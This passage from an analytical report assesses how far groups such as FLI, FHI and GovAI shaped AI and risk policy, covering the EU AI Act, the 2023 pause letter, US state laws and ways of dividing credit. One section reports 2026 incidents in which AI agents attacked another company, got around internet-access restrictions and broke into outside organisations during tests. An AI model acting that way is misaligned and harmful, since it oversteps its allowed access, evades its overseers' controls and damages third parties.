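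The loophole also remains partly open. Under Article 25, the maker of an ordinary AI system still does not have to help a customer who turns it into a high-risk one, if the maker has clearly ruled out that use. FLI also did not get everything it wanted from the AI Office. Brakel and Uuk had asked for regular talks with civil society, advance notice of planned releases and access to models for independent researchers. Developers must notify the Commission about very large models, which gives it some warning, but they do not have to share their release plans.

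Every request that succeeded, even partly, already had the support of Parliament or the Council when FLI wrote its July paper (second column). The two that neither had endorsed, customer checks and outside assessment, failed. FLI had been asking for outside assessment since March 2022, and it had pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft supported some form of customer checks. So the July paper alone gives little reason to think that FLI changed the text in the last five months of negotiation.

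The result looks much better for FLI with an earlier starting point. In November 2021 the governments' draft left out general-purpose AI, which FLI wanted included. Measured from that draft, all five articles are a gain. Some of the positions that FLI supported in July 2023 may even have resulted from its lobbying the year before. But every other group that wanted such rules gained just as much. Preference attainment measures whether a group got what it wanted, which can happen through luck or because the group agreed with the majority.

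### Allies with other reasons

FLI was one of many groups that opposed excluding general-purpose systems. ALLAI, a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, argued in early 2022 that the exclusion would leave small businesses with requirements they might not be able to meet. FLI repeated this argument in its March and May papers and credited ALLAI.

In April 2023 a group of researchers published a policy brief making a similar case. Its leaders, listed in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, came from AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere. Like FLI, they preferred the Council's broad definition and wanted to stop developers from avoiding responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The brief had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk, should not be excluded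 from AI Act*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023) collected further recommendations from a workshop of academics and activists that July.

Timnit Gebru, one of the leaders of the April brief, is a prominent critic of the focus on existential risk. Weeks earlier, she and three colleagues had attacked FLI's pause letter for dwelling on imagined future dangers instead of harms that AI companies were already causing. They disagreed with FLI about why AI was dangerous but wanted nearly the same clause in the law, which makes it harder to credit the rules to concern about extinction.

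Some of FLI's material also seems to have circulated among its allies. A paper by Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, describes general-purpose AI in nearly the same sentences as FLI's May 2022 paper. One group may have copied the other, or both may have used a shared draft, so organizations that make the same point may not have reached it independently.

### The rules in late 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

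The centralized system is close to what FLI wanted. In December 2023 the presidency of the Council of the EU explained in a note that national authorities would continue to supervise AI systems in general, while the new AI Office would oversee general-purpose models. But the AI Office's officials are not independent of the Commission, which also has to consider European industry and relations with the United States.

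The law's effect depends heavily on a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses large technology companies of using their access to weaken the code. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach." The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and is hardly neutral, but developers did have an obvious interest in a weaker code. Under the final version, developers are expected to get outside evaluations of the riskiest models in many cases, which is a small part of what FLI had requested without success. Companies do not have to sign the code, and Meta refused.

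On the six-stage scale, the rules have reached implementation. Two months of enforcement powers are too few to judge their effect.

### The 2023 pause letter

FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a pause.

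The letter was about 600 words long, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, an early FLI donor. News organizations around the world covered it, which was an unusual amount of publicity for a small nonprofit.

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act, including its two lead negotiators, responded to FLI's letter with an open letter of their own. They thought parts of FLI's letter were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention. They promised to include rules for it in the Act and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a summit. This is stronger evidence of the letter's influence than the number of signatures, because legislators named it within weeks and connected it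 to a bill they were drafting.

The evidence doesn't show that FLI's open letter changed the EU's AI Act. The Council had settled its position on general-purpose AI more than three months before FLI published the letter, and Parliament was already working on its own position. In an expert statement to the German Bundestag, Muller wrote that "several open letters" had put general-purpose AI in a more critical light. She also listed ChatGPT, newer AI agents built on GPT-4 and an Italian investigation into ChatGPT, so the letter was only one of the reasons politicians were worried that spring.

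No government imposed the pause. Italy came closest that spring, when its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks. The authority acted over concerns about privacy and children's access, and it restricted a product already on sale, not the training of a new model.

The laboratories did not announce a joint pause either. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that his company was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to for the next six months. He was describing OpenAI's own plans rather than complying with the letter, which he had criticized the month before for lacking technical detail.

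Besides the pause, FLI wanted governments to set up dedicated AI regulators, track very capable systems and large amounts of computing power, and build a system of audits and certification. These requests had more success. The EU created an AI Office and made developers report very large training runs, though it did not require certification. But FLI and others had been pressing for European rules long before the letter, so these results are weak evidence of the letter's own effect.

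In the United States, some legislators remained unconvinced. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quoted Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, as saying that fear of advanced models was not enough to justify legislation and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm." Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House task force on AI, opposed licenses for advanced models and said that more of his colleagues now doubted the danger. Both had clearly heard the warnings, but Lieu wanted a more precise account of the problem than a short open letter could give him.

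### The 2025 statement and the company pauses

In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until developers could make it reliably safe and controllable and the public supported it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

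The new demand was less specific than the old one, which would make it harder to enforce. A regulator can check, at least roughly, whether a company is training a model larger than GPT-4, and can easily tell whether six months have passed. It would be much harder to decide whether a model in training was going to become superintelligent, or when the public had given enough support. The statement showed that FLI could now bring together people who agreed on almost nothing else, but no government has adopted the prohibition.

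In 2026 two leading AI companies did pause some of their training, but for reasons of their own. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused more training in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests, and the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

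In these pauses, each company acted alone, stopped only some of its work and decided for itself when to resume, whereas FLI had asked for an industry-wide pause that outsiders could verify. The incidents are enough to explain the pauses, since a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has good reason to stop and find out why. Three years of campaigning may have made executives more willing to consider a pause, but crediting FLI would require more direct evidence, such as an internal document or a statement from someone who took part in the decision.

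### American state laws

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) clearest involvement in state legislation was with California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In its annual report for that year, FLI wrote that its campaign against deepfakes had played "an instrumental role" in supporting the bill. FLI didn't explain there how the campaign had helped, and SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic harm from very large models, not deepfakes.

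California passed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and they often help to draft it. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, named Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. He also said he had drawn on recommendations from an expert group the governor had convened after the veto.

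FLI was not a sponsor of the bill, but it had worked with one of the sponsors, Encode, on the deepfake campaign. FLI could therefore have contributed ideas or support through Encode without appearing in the official account of the bill, though their earlier partnership does not prove that it did.

Lobbying records are of limited help. The contract that ProPublica lists for FLI is federal, and federal filings cover lobbying of Congress and national agencies, not state legislatures. California and New York keep their own registers. Anyone who wanted to credit FLI with California's SB 53, or with New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, would have to start with those registers and then ask the legislators who wrote the bills, because even a registered lobbyist may have asked for something that legislators left out.

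In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. FLI's monthly newsletter, which had more than 44,000 subscribers, put the ban in its headline, *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* (2025). The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected, and Republican senators probably had more reason to listen to governors from their own party than to FLI.

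More recently, FLI has tried to reach voters directly with an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human," in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Space War. All five states elect a US senator in November 2026, so the campaign may be aimed at future members of Congress as much as state legislators. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House have called FLI's work doomerism that would help China win the AI race.

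## Would the policy changes have happened without the centers?

Some of the policy changes would probably have happened without the centers, at least in a similar form. In the best-documented case, Britain promised to review how it assesses risk, but officials had commissioned such a review two months earlier. For most of the other changes, nobody has published enough evidence to say how likely they were without the centers.

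### Why a policy rarely has a single cause

Several things usually push a government toward a decision at once. For example, both *Future Proof* and ChatGPT came before the British government's AI taskforce. Either might have been enough, or ministers might have needed both. In disaster planning, COVID-19 made politicians more willing to listen to the centers, but it also gave officials who had never heard of the centers good reason to doubt their own plans.

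Even the people who make a decision may have different reasons for it. In July 2022 the Cabinet Office split up the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the unit that had prepared for emergencies and responded to them since 2001. One half now deals with immediate crises and the other with long-term resilience. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 1 Public Hearing on 22 June 2023* (2023) records a lawyer for the inquiry asking Roger Hargreaves, who was running the secretariat at the time of the split, whether the pandemic had caused it. He replied that COVID-19 was prominent for some of those involved, but that many cared more about the government's poor performance in emergencies abroad.

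Hargreaves also called the split "quite a finely balanced decision." A little influence can change a decision that close, so several groups could each be right to think that theirs did. A center that had asked for more long-term planning could easily present the new resilience directorate as its success, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

Credit is even harder to assign when officials already agree with a center. An official who wants a reform may welcome an outside report because it helps her persuade her colleagues. She may invite the researchers to a meeting, quote them and thank them afterward, just as she would if they had changed her mind. The report still mattered if she would have lost the argument without it, but only she and her colleagues are likely to know whether it did.

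### Three ways to divide the credit

An organization's attribution share is its portion of all the outside work behind a policy change, so these shares add up to 100%. Its counterfactual share is the probability that the change would not have happened without it. Counterfactual shares can add up to more than 100% if the change depended on every organization, or to less if it depended on no single one.

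Suppose organizations A, B and C campaign for a yearly government review of extreme risks, and the government adopts one. A does half the work, and B and C do a quarter each. Their attribution shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, whether or not the work made any difference.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a third way to divide the credit. If the organizations joined the campaign one at a time, each would get credit for how much it raised the chance of success when it joined. An organization's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining, such as the six possible orders for three organizations.

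Suppose the government would have refused to hold a review unless organizations A, B and C had all campaigned for it. If any one of them had not campaigned, there would have been no review, so each has a counterfactual share of 100%. If they join the campaign one at a time, only the last to join makes a difference. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

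If any one of the three could have persuaded the government alone, each has a counterfactual share of 0%, because the other two would have succeeded without it. The first to join then gets all the credit in the Shapley calculation. Each comes first in two of the six possible orders, so the Shapley values are again one third.

Or suppose that A has access to ministers, while B and C are research institutes that can each supply a workable proposal. The campaign needs A and either B or C. A's counterfactual share is 100%, while B and C have 0% each because either can replace the other. A makes the difference whenever it joins second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. If A joins first, the next institute to join makes the difference. The Shapley values are therefore two thirds for A and one sixth each for B and C.

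The example so far assumes that the review had no chance without a campaign. Suppose instead that the campaign needed all three organizations, but there was a 60% chance that the government would have set up the review anyway, perhaps after an epidemic. Removing any one organization lowers the probability from 100% to 60%, so each has a counterfactual share of 40%. The Shapley value divides those 40 percentage points equally, giving about 13% to each organization and leaving the other 60% unassigned.

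| What the change depended on | Counterfactual shares of A, B and C | Shapley values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| All three organizations | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of them | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A, with either B or C | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| All three, but with a 60% chance of the change anyway | 40%, 40%, 40% | About 13% each |

The counterfactual share is useful to a donor who is deciding whether to fund one organization and expects the others to continue. But it can mislead donors who add up their results. If the change depended on all three organizations, three donors could each claim full credit, and one policy would be counted three times. If any one organization was enough, each donor would conclude that its grant had achieved nothing, and if all three then stopped giving, the next campaign would fail. The Shapley value avoids counting the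 same success twice.

However, calculating a Shapley value requires knowing what would have happened with every possible combination of organizations. There are eight combinations for three organizations and 1,024 for ten, and only one of them happens. The result also depends on what counts as a separate organization. If the campaign needs all three and A splits into two groups that are both necessary, each of the four gets a quarter of the credit, so A's former staff get half instead of a third.

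Credit is hard to assign because the centers overlap so much. Hilton and Baylon ran the secretariat of the parliamentary group for future generations, but they wrote their paper on risk management as research affiliates of CSER, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it. The group, CSER and the fund could all claim credit for the paper.

A counterfactual share also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a campaign brings about a reform that officials would have made by themselves two years later. The campaign's share is 100% on the day of the reform and 0% two years later. The campaign achieved two extra years of the policy, which could matter a lot if a disaster happens during them.

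### The parliamentary group's scores

The secretariat of the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations published unusually detailed estimates of its own influence. The group cost about £38,000 to run in the 15 months to May 2020, enough for roughly one full-time employee, and about £63,500 over the next 13 months. In their 2021 report, Brian and Hilton counted one major policy win for roughly every £35,000 spent.

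The figure of about £33,800 per win seems to be the total of £101,500 divided by three. The three wins were a House of Lords committee on risk planning, the government's promise to review its risk assessment, and Scotland's plan for a Future Generations Commissioner.

Brian and Hilton also gave attribution and counterfactual shares for the last two. Hilton revised the scores in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), where he combined the Lords committee and the promised review into one item.

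| Claimed win | Attribution share | Counterfactual share | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish commissioner, 2021 | 95% | 95% | Medium |
| Scottish commissioner, 2025 | 45% | 95% | Low |
| Promise to review risk assessment, 2021 | 85% | 67% | High |
| Promised review and Lords committee, 2025 | 50% | 67% | Medium, with a question mark |

The cost per win depends heavily on how one counts salaries and credit. The staff accepted low salaries, and the group estimated that the 15 months to May 2020 would otherwise have cost about £80,000, which raises the cost per win to about £48,000. Hilton (2025) attributes to the group 45% of the work behind one win and 50% of the work behind the other. Together, those shares amount to 0.95 of a win for the whole £101,500, or about £107,000 per win.

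Hilton lowered the Scottish attribution share because other organizations had kept up the pressure since 2021, but he left the counterfactual share at 95%. Both figures can be right, since a group may do less than half the work and still be indispensable at the start. But if other organizations cared enough to campaign for four years, one of them might eventually have proposed a commissioner. A share of 95% is more plausible for a plan in 2021 than for one at any time before 2025.

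It looks high even for 2021. Brian and Hilton gave much of the credit to Philippa Whitford, the MP who took the idea to her party's conference. They counted her work as the parliamentary group's because she was one of its vice-chairs. But she was also a politician in the SNP, Scotland's governing party, and crediting her work to the party instead would give the group a much smaller share.

The quoted passage from the SNP's election manifesto promises a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, but it doesn't mention a commissioner either. Two members of the Scottish Green Party then joined the government, and one of them, Patrick Harvie, was responsible for appointing a commissioner. The Greens may have asked for the post, in which case the group deserves more credit for the promised law than for the commissioner. Records of the talks between the two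 parties might settle this.

### Can insiders estimate their own influence?

As an insider, Hilton knew which officials had answered his emails, what they had told him in private and how much work his allies had done. But advocates rarely see what rival groups send to the same officials, and almost never see the plans officials had before anyone contacted them. So insiders are probably better at estimating their attribution share than their counterfactual share.

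Before Hilton wrote his paper, he and Brian would have put the chance of a government review at less than 10%. The government then agreed so easily that they suspected they had been "suggesting things in line with internal government plans," and they raised their estimate of the chance that it would have happened anyway to about a third. They were right to raise it, but they had no evidence of the internal plans and had to guess by how much.

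Brian and Hilton advised other campaigners to push "on doors that will open if pushed." This is sensible for a small group with little money, but changes that are easy to win are also more likely to happen without a campaign. They noted that campaigning for something that will happen anyway has no benefit, but it is difficult to tell from outside the government which changes those are.

In other ways, the scores are more credible than most claims about influence. The group set targets in advance and reported meeting only 59% of them. It had spoken to UN officials before the Secretary-General proposed an envoy for future generations, but Brian and Hilton rated its role in the UN proposals as "negligible." They also warned that the group's later results might be closer to average after such a good start.

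Asking each organization involved separately for its attribution share would be a simple way to improve such estimates. The shares should add up to 100%, so a total of 250% would show that some organizations had claimed too much. This check doesn't work for counterfactual shares, which can correctly add up to far more than 100%. It would also help to agree on whose work counts. Hilton's definition covers work by outside actors, but it is unclear whether that includes experts the government hired.

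### Outside evaluations

Outside evaluators have not produced better figures. Founders Pledge, an organization that advises entrepreneurs on giving to charity, recommended the group to donors. Its *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* praises the group's "concrete preliminary impact on UK policymaking" and lists much the same wins as the group's own reports, but doesn't estimate the group's share of the credit for any of them. It describes the launch of Hilton's paper and adds that the government "has since" promised to review its method, which shows only that the promise came after the launch.

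Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* shows that its donors gave money to the group, so Founders Pledge was not entirely detached. Funding a group after recommending it suggests the recommendation was sincere, but any later evaluation by Founders Pledge would also be a judgment on its donors' grant.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, once recommended the parliamentary group based on Founders Pledge's evaluation. It never evaluated the group itself, and the group dropped off its list only because it decided to rely solely on evaluators it had investigated. Its recommendation therefore added no independent evidence to Founders Pledge's evaluation, which probably relied largely on what the group had reported about itself.

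One claim also became stronger when another organization repeated it. Founders Pledge wrote that the group had supported Martin Rees in calling for the Lords committee. According to Giving What We Can, the group "created" the committee.

The most ambitious outside attempt was Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), which set out to test whether an evaluator could quantify the impact of groups concerned with the distant future. Sempere did not produce estimates he could use to rank them. He would first have had to resolve the uncertainties about each organization and then convert its results to a common unit. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can use deaths prevented, but it is hard to compare the value of a promised review with that of a parliamentary committee.

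Brian and Hilton quote a favorable outside review, probably this one, which called the group "very inexpensive" and said that its staff could be paid better. That is a judgment about salaries, so it isn't evidence that the group achieved anything.

### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method for finding out what caused a particular event. An investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and looks for it. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera distinguished several kinds of evidence, two of which are especially useful here.

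If a center's report changed a decision, someone involved must have known about the report, or at least its ideas, before making the decision. Van Evera called this kind of requirement a hoop test: a claim must pass it to remain plausible. Passing proves little, since officials ignore many of the reports they read, but a claim that fails is almost certainly wrong.

Van Evera called nearly conclusive evidence a smoking gun. An example would be an internal memo in which an official recommends a policy and cites the center's report as the reason. A claim that the center influenced the policy can be true even if no such memo exists, because officials often don't write down their reasons.

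Suppose an investigator is 30% confident that a center's paper caused a decision, and then finds a thank-you letter from an official. Suppose also that the chance of such a letter is 80% if the paper caused the decision and 40% if it didn't, because officials also send them out of politeness. The letter should then raise the investigator's confidence to about 46%.

An internal memo crediting the paper would be rarer. Suppose the investigator has a 20% chance of finding one if the paper mattered and a 1% chance if it didn't. Finding the memo should raise the investigator's confidence that the paper mattered from 30% to about 90%, while not finding it should lower that confidence only to about 26%.

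The best evidence usually comes from successive drafts of a policy, dated correspondence and interviews with the officials who wrote it. Drafts show when a sentence appeared or changed, and correspondence shows what the drafters had received by then. In interviews, it is better to mention the center only after asking officials why they changed the policy, since many people will politely agree that a report was helpful if asked directly.

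### Who caused the review of Britain's risk assessment?

Enough of this evidence is public to test the claim that Hilton's paper led the government to review its National Security Risk Assessment. The best government source is Roger Hargreaves, who took over the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in October 2020, just before the main events. His written evidence to the inquiry is *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (2023).

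| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2019 | Officials produce two assessments, one covering domestic emergencies over five years and the other covering wider security risks over 20 |
| 2019 | Officials combine the two and assess the likelihood of every risk over two years |
| After the 2019 assessment | Officials choose questions about their method for outside experts to examine |
| November 2020 | Cabinet Office staff promise a review of the method in a private email |
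| January 2021 | The Cabinet Office commissions the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method |
| February 2021 | The parliamentary group launches Hilton's paper |
| March 2021 | The government publicly promises to review its approach |
| 2022 | Officials finish the new assessment, using a revised method |

Officials may have had the paper before they decided on a review, because Brian and Hilton list the November email among the things that followed the writing of the paper. But Brian and Hilton don't say when officials first saw it. They also cite civil servants' attendance at the launch as evidence of the paper's influence, but the launch came three months after the email, so it cannot have caused the decision.

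Brian and Hilton also seem to have misdated the Academy's work. They wrote that the government commissioned it in June 2021, which would make it look like a result of the public promise in March. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* gives the date as January. If that is right, the government had already begun the work when it publicly promised it.

A review would almost certainly have happened without Hilton's paper. Hargreaves writes that officials review the method before they finish each new assessment, and the next one was due in 2021. Hargreaves's statement became public in 2023, but Hilton still put the counterfactual share at 67% two years later.

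It is more plausible that Hilton's paper may only have helped make an ordinary review more ambitious. According to Hargreaves, officials had usually changed the method very little from one assessment to the next. This time they carried out an extensive internal review, invited outside criticism and delayed the assessment by a year to use the results. But COVID-19 could also have made the review more ambitious, and the 2021 report offers no evidence that would separate their effects.

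The content of the reforms doesn't show whether they would have happened without the centers either. In his review, Hilton credits the government with looking further ahead and relying less on "reasonable worst-case scenarios," which describe the worst form of a disaster that planners can reasonably expect, and notes that his paper had raised both points. But according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), officials themselves asked the Academy about alternatives to these scenarios. They had also used the same five-year period for domestic emergencies until 2019, so they didn't need an outside group to suggest it.

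The origin of the officials' questions would be worth investigating, because the Academy says only that the officials chose them after the 2019 assessment. If a draft from before Hilton's paper already included the question about worst-case scenarios, officials had thought of it independently. If the question first appeared a week after they received his paper, his claim would be much stronger.

Others could claim credit for the same reforms. The Royal Academy of Engineering says its review built on its own earlier report about Britain's resilience. In *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register* (2023), the University of Sheffield credited the review, which one of its engineers had led, with contributing to changes in the 2023 assessment. The UK Government wrote that several hundred people had contributed, including academics, members of parliament and local emergency planners. Giving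 the parliamentary group 50% of the credit leaves little for everyone else, unless most of the other contributions count as the government's own work.

Hilton received a letter of thanks, which Brian and Hilton attribute to the Deputy National Security Adviser. It is weak evidence of influence because the Integrated Review was a long document on many subjects. Brian and Hilton also report that the paper "apparently" reached John Bew, who led the review. Comparing drafts from before and after he received it would show whether the sentence about risk assessment changed.

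Hargreaves would be the obvious person to interview, though he might not remember one paper among so many. At the inquiry, a lawyer asked him about a critical report from the National Preparedness Commission, an outside body on resilience. BBC News reported that he called it one of many reports the government receives and said he had not prioritized its comments over others. He did agree with a lot of it. This is a common difficulty with such interviews, because an official who already agreed with a report cannot easily say how much it influenced him.

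The group has a better claim to credit for the Lords committee on risk planning. Rees and 16 other members of the group supported the request for it, and it was one of only three such committees that the Lords set up in 2020. The APPG for Future Generations reported that nobody else had asked for an inquiry into risk management as a whole. If the other committee proposals from that year confirm this, the counterfactual share could be very high. But Rees was probably as necessary as the secretariat. If the committee depended on both, each has a counterfactual share of 100% and a Shapley value of one half.

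The committee's own effect is harder to establish. The group cited research by Benton and Russell (2013), which found that governments implement about 40% of select committees' recommendations. Ministers already intended to do some of what was recommended, so the share that committees cause must be lower.

The group lost its only staff member to a family emergency in early 2024 and had no secretariat until late 2025. Hilton found that other organizations had taken over the follow-up work, so the group was by then apparently replaceable, like B and C in the example, though it may not have been when it started.

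### What no method can measure

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that evaluators should judge advocates over a long period instead of scoring individual campaigns. Stronger opponents or an election that changes the government can decide a campaign's outcome, however well it was run. A tactic that worked once may also fail the next time because opponents learn from it. They therefore recommend looking at an organization's skill, reputation and ability to adapt, and accept that this takes judgment rather than a formula.

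This approach fits the centers fairly well, since they spend years preparing for opportunities that may never come. But it relies on the opinions of experts in the field, many of whom are friends or colleagues of the people they would be judging. When the parliamentary group surveyed its contacts in 2021, everyone who replied said it had helped their work in some way.

John Mayne developed contribution analysis, a more modest method, to evaluate public programs. The evaluator sets out how a program was supposed to work, checks whether each step happened and considers other explanations. If the evidence supports the account, the evaluator concludes that the program contributed to the result, without giving a percentage. For the review of risk assessment, this might be the strongest conclusion the public evidence can support, and even that would require showing that officials read Hilton's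 paper in time.

Most of these methods also start from a visible policy change, so they tend to miss work that produced none. For example, the parliamentary group's staff worked on an inquiry into long-term policymaking that took evidence from former ministers and heads of the Civil Service. Not counting its events, the inquiry took about 20% of their time in the 15 months to May 2020 and 10% in the next 13 months, but the group never published its findings. Tracing only the group's successes would miss this project, although the £101,500 includes its cost.

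Centers sometimes succeed by preventing a policy change. If a center persuades officials not to cut a pandemic stockpile, there may be no new policy or announcement to trace, and only those officials would know that they had planned the cut.

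## Was raising the profile of catastrophic risk the main achievement?

On AI, raising the profile of catastrophic risk was probably the centers' largest achievement, though AI companies, well-known scientists and a series of alarming incidents did more than the centers to raise it. Political attention has also been unreliable, peaking in 2023, falling in 2025 and rising again in 2026. The people the centers trained may have mattered as much as the attention, but their influence is harder to see.

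### The argument

The case for attention as the main achievement has four steps:

1. Human extinction was a marginal subject in politics when FHI opened in 2005, and governments now discuss it officially.
2. The centers helped to bring about this change.
3. Governments carried out few of the centers' specific proposals, and usually weakened the ones they adopted.
4. The change in attention is therefore the centers' main result.

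Sandberg comes close to arguing this. He writes that many of FHI's topics "once elicited sneers of derision" but had since entered "the intellectual Overton window," the range of ideas considered acceptable to discuss. He also says that world leaders now take the governance of advanced AI seriously, after long regarding it as eccentric. When FHI closed, The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* similarly credited *Superintelligence* with starting a worldwide discussion.

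But Sandberg doesn't conclude that raising the profile of catastrophic risk was FHI's main achievement, because he believes that FHI had significant policy impact too. He is also describing a change in what scholars take seriously, which can happen long before a minister spends any time on the subject.

Recent events in Britain support the first step. In 2018 a House of Lords committee decided that superintelligence did not need its attention. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or control. He relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster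 than people's ability to oversee it.

The institute's officials could have reached their conclusion without reading Bostrom. Their warning does resemble his *Superintelligence*, which discusses self-improving AI at length, but the mathematician I. J. Good had described the same process in 1965, and the institute based its warning on what AI companies were doing in 2026.

If governments adopted few of the centers' proposals, drawing attention to catastrophic risk might be the centers' main achievement, or the centers might have achieved little of any kind. To show that it was their main achievement, one would have to show that they caused much of the attention, that it was worth having, and that nothing else they did mattered more. Critics and defenders of the centers have reasons to doubt each of these claims.

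### Influence through people and offshoots

A list of adopted proposals leaves out anything that happened because someone from the centers later joined a government. Once a subject was established, FHI deliberately handed it on to others, and Sandberg writes that FHI had "great fitness in propagating successors."

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a team at FHI, is the best-documented successor. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Much of its work is training. It received about 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships that year and hosted 81 fellows, or 74 according to the director's note in the same report. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

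Some of those jobs are in government. GovAI's annual report for 2024 lists graduates at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. The center also lends researchers to the British department and to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises its members on policy.

Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the riskiest AI models. That role put him much closer to an official text than submitting written evidence, which officials might not read.

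The career of Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, is even more striking. She helped to found GovAI at FHI and later led OpenAI's governance work, according to her GovAI profile, *Jade Leung*. In August 2025 the British government also made her the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. None of the invitations FHI's researchers had received to speak to Parliament gave them this much access.

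Published evidence does not establish a link from FHI, through Leung and the institute, to Burnham's warning. It does not show who wrote the letter or what the writers had learned from FHI. Leung had worked at OpenAI between FHI and the institute, and the institute had about 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

Former FHI staff also went to AI companies. Ough notes that Jan Leike, after working at FHI, helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgments of their answers. He later led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend, and then moved to Anthropic. Technical work of this kind can make later policies possible, because regulators can require only safety measures that someone has invented, but it is not itself influence on governments.

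These careers are uncertain evidence of what the centers achieved. A job in government gives someone only access until they change a decision. GovAI also accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants, and people who were that strong would often have found good jobs without the fellowship. When GovAI surveyed its former fellows in 2024, the average respondent thought the program had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But respondents had to guess how their careers would have gone without the program, and gratitude may have raised their estimates.

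Even so, a year could matter a lot. Britain set up its AI taskforce within months of ChatGPT's release, and someone ready to join in 2023 could influence how it worked. An equally able person who joined in 2024 would have arrived after many of the early decisions were made.

Officials and advisers can prepare a law, but their work does not guarantee a policy, because only ministers can decide to give a bill parliamentary time. In October 2024 GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) held a workshop on the British government's planned law on advanced AI. GovAI also had researchers on loan to the responsible department that year. But the ministers had other priorities, and in December 2025 the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that they had still not introduced a bill.

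FHI's share of the credit also shrinks over time. Most of GovAI's growth came after it left Oxford, with its own managers and donors.

The strongest objection to treating public attention as the centers' main achievement is that training people may have mattered as much. Neither a count of mentions nor a list of adopted proposals would include those people. A staff history of the AI Security Institute would be better evidence if it showed how many of its senior staff came through the centers' programs and what they did differently from their colleagues.

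### Attention as the first stage of policy

Governments rarely act on a subject they have never noticed, so it may be a mistake to treat attention and policy as competing results, as this argument does. Agenda-setting may come first, with policy following when political conditions allow. If so, one would expect few adopted proposals while the process is unfinished.

GovAI's history fits this view. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls that the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" when the work began about ten years ago. Few people then wanted advice on governing them. The AI Security Institute was founded in a hurry, but it could draw on researchers who had been thinking about the subject for years. By 2024 it was publishing papers with GovAI on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

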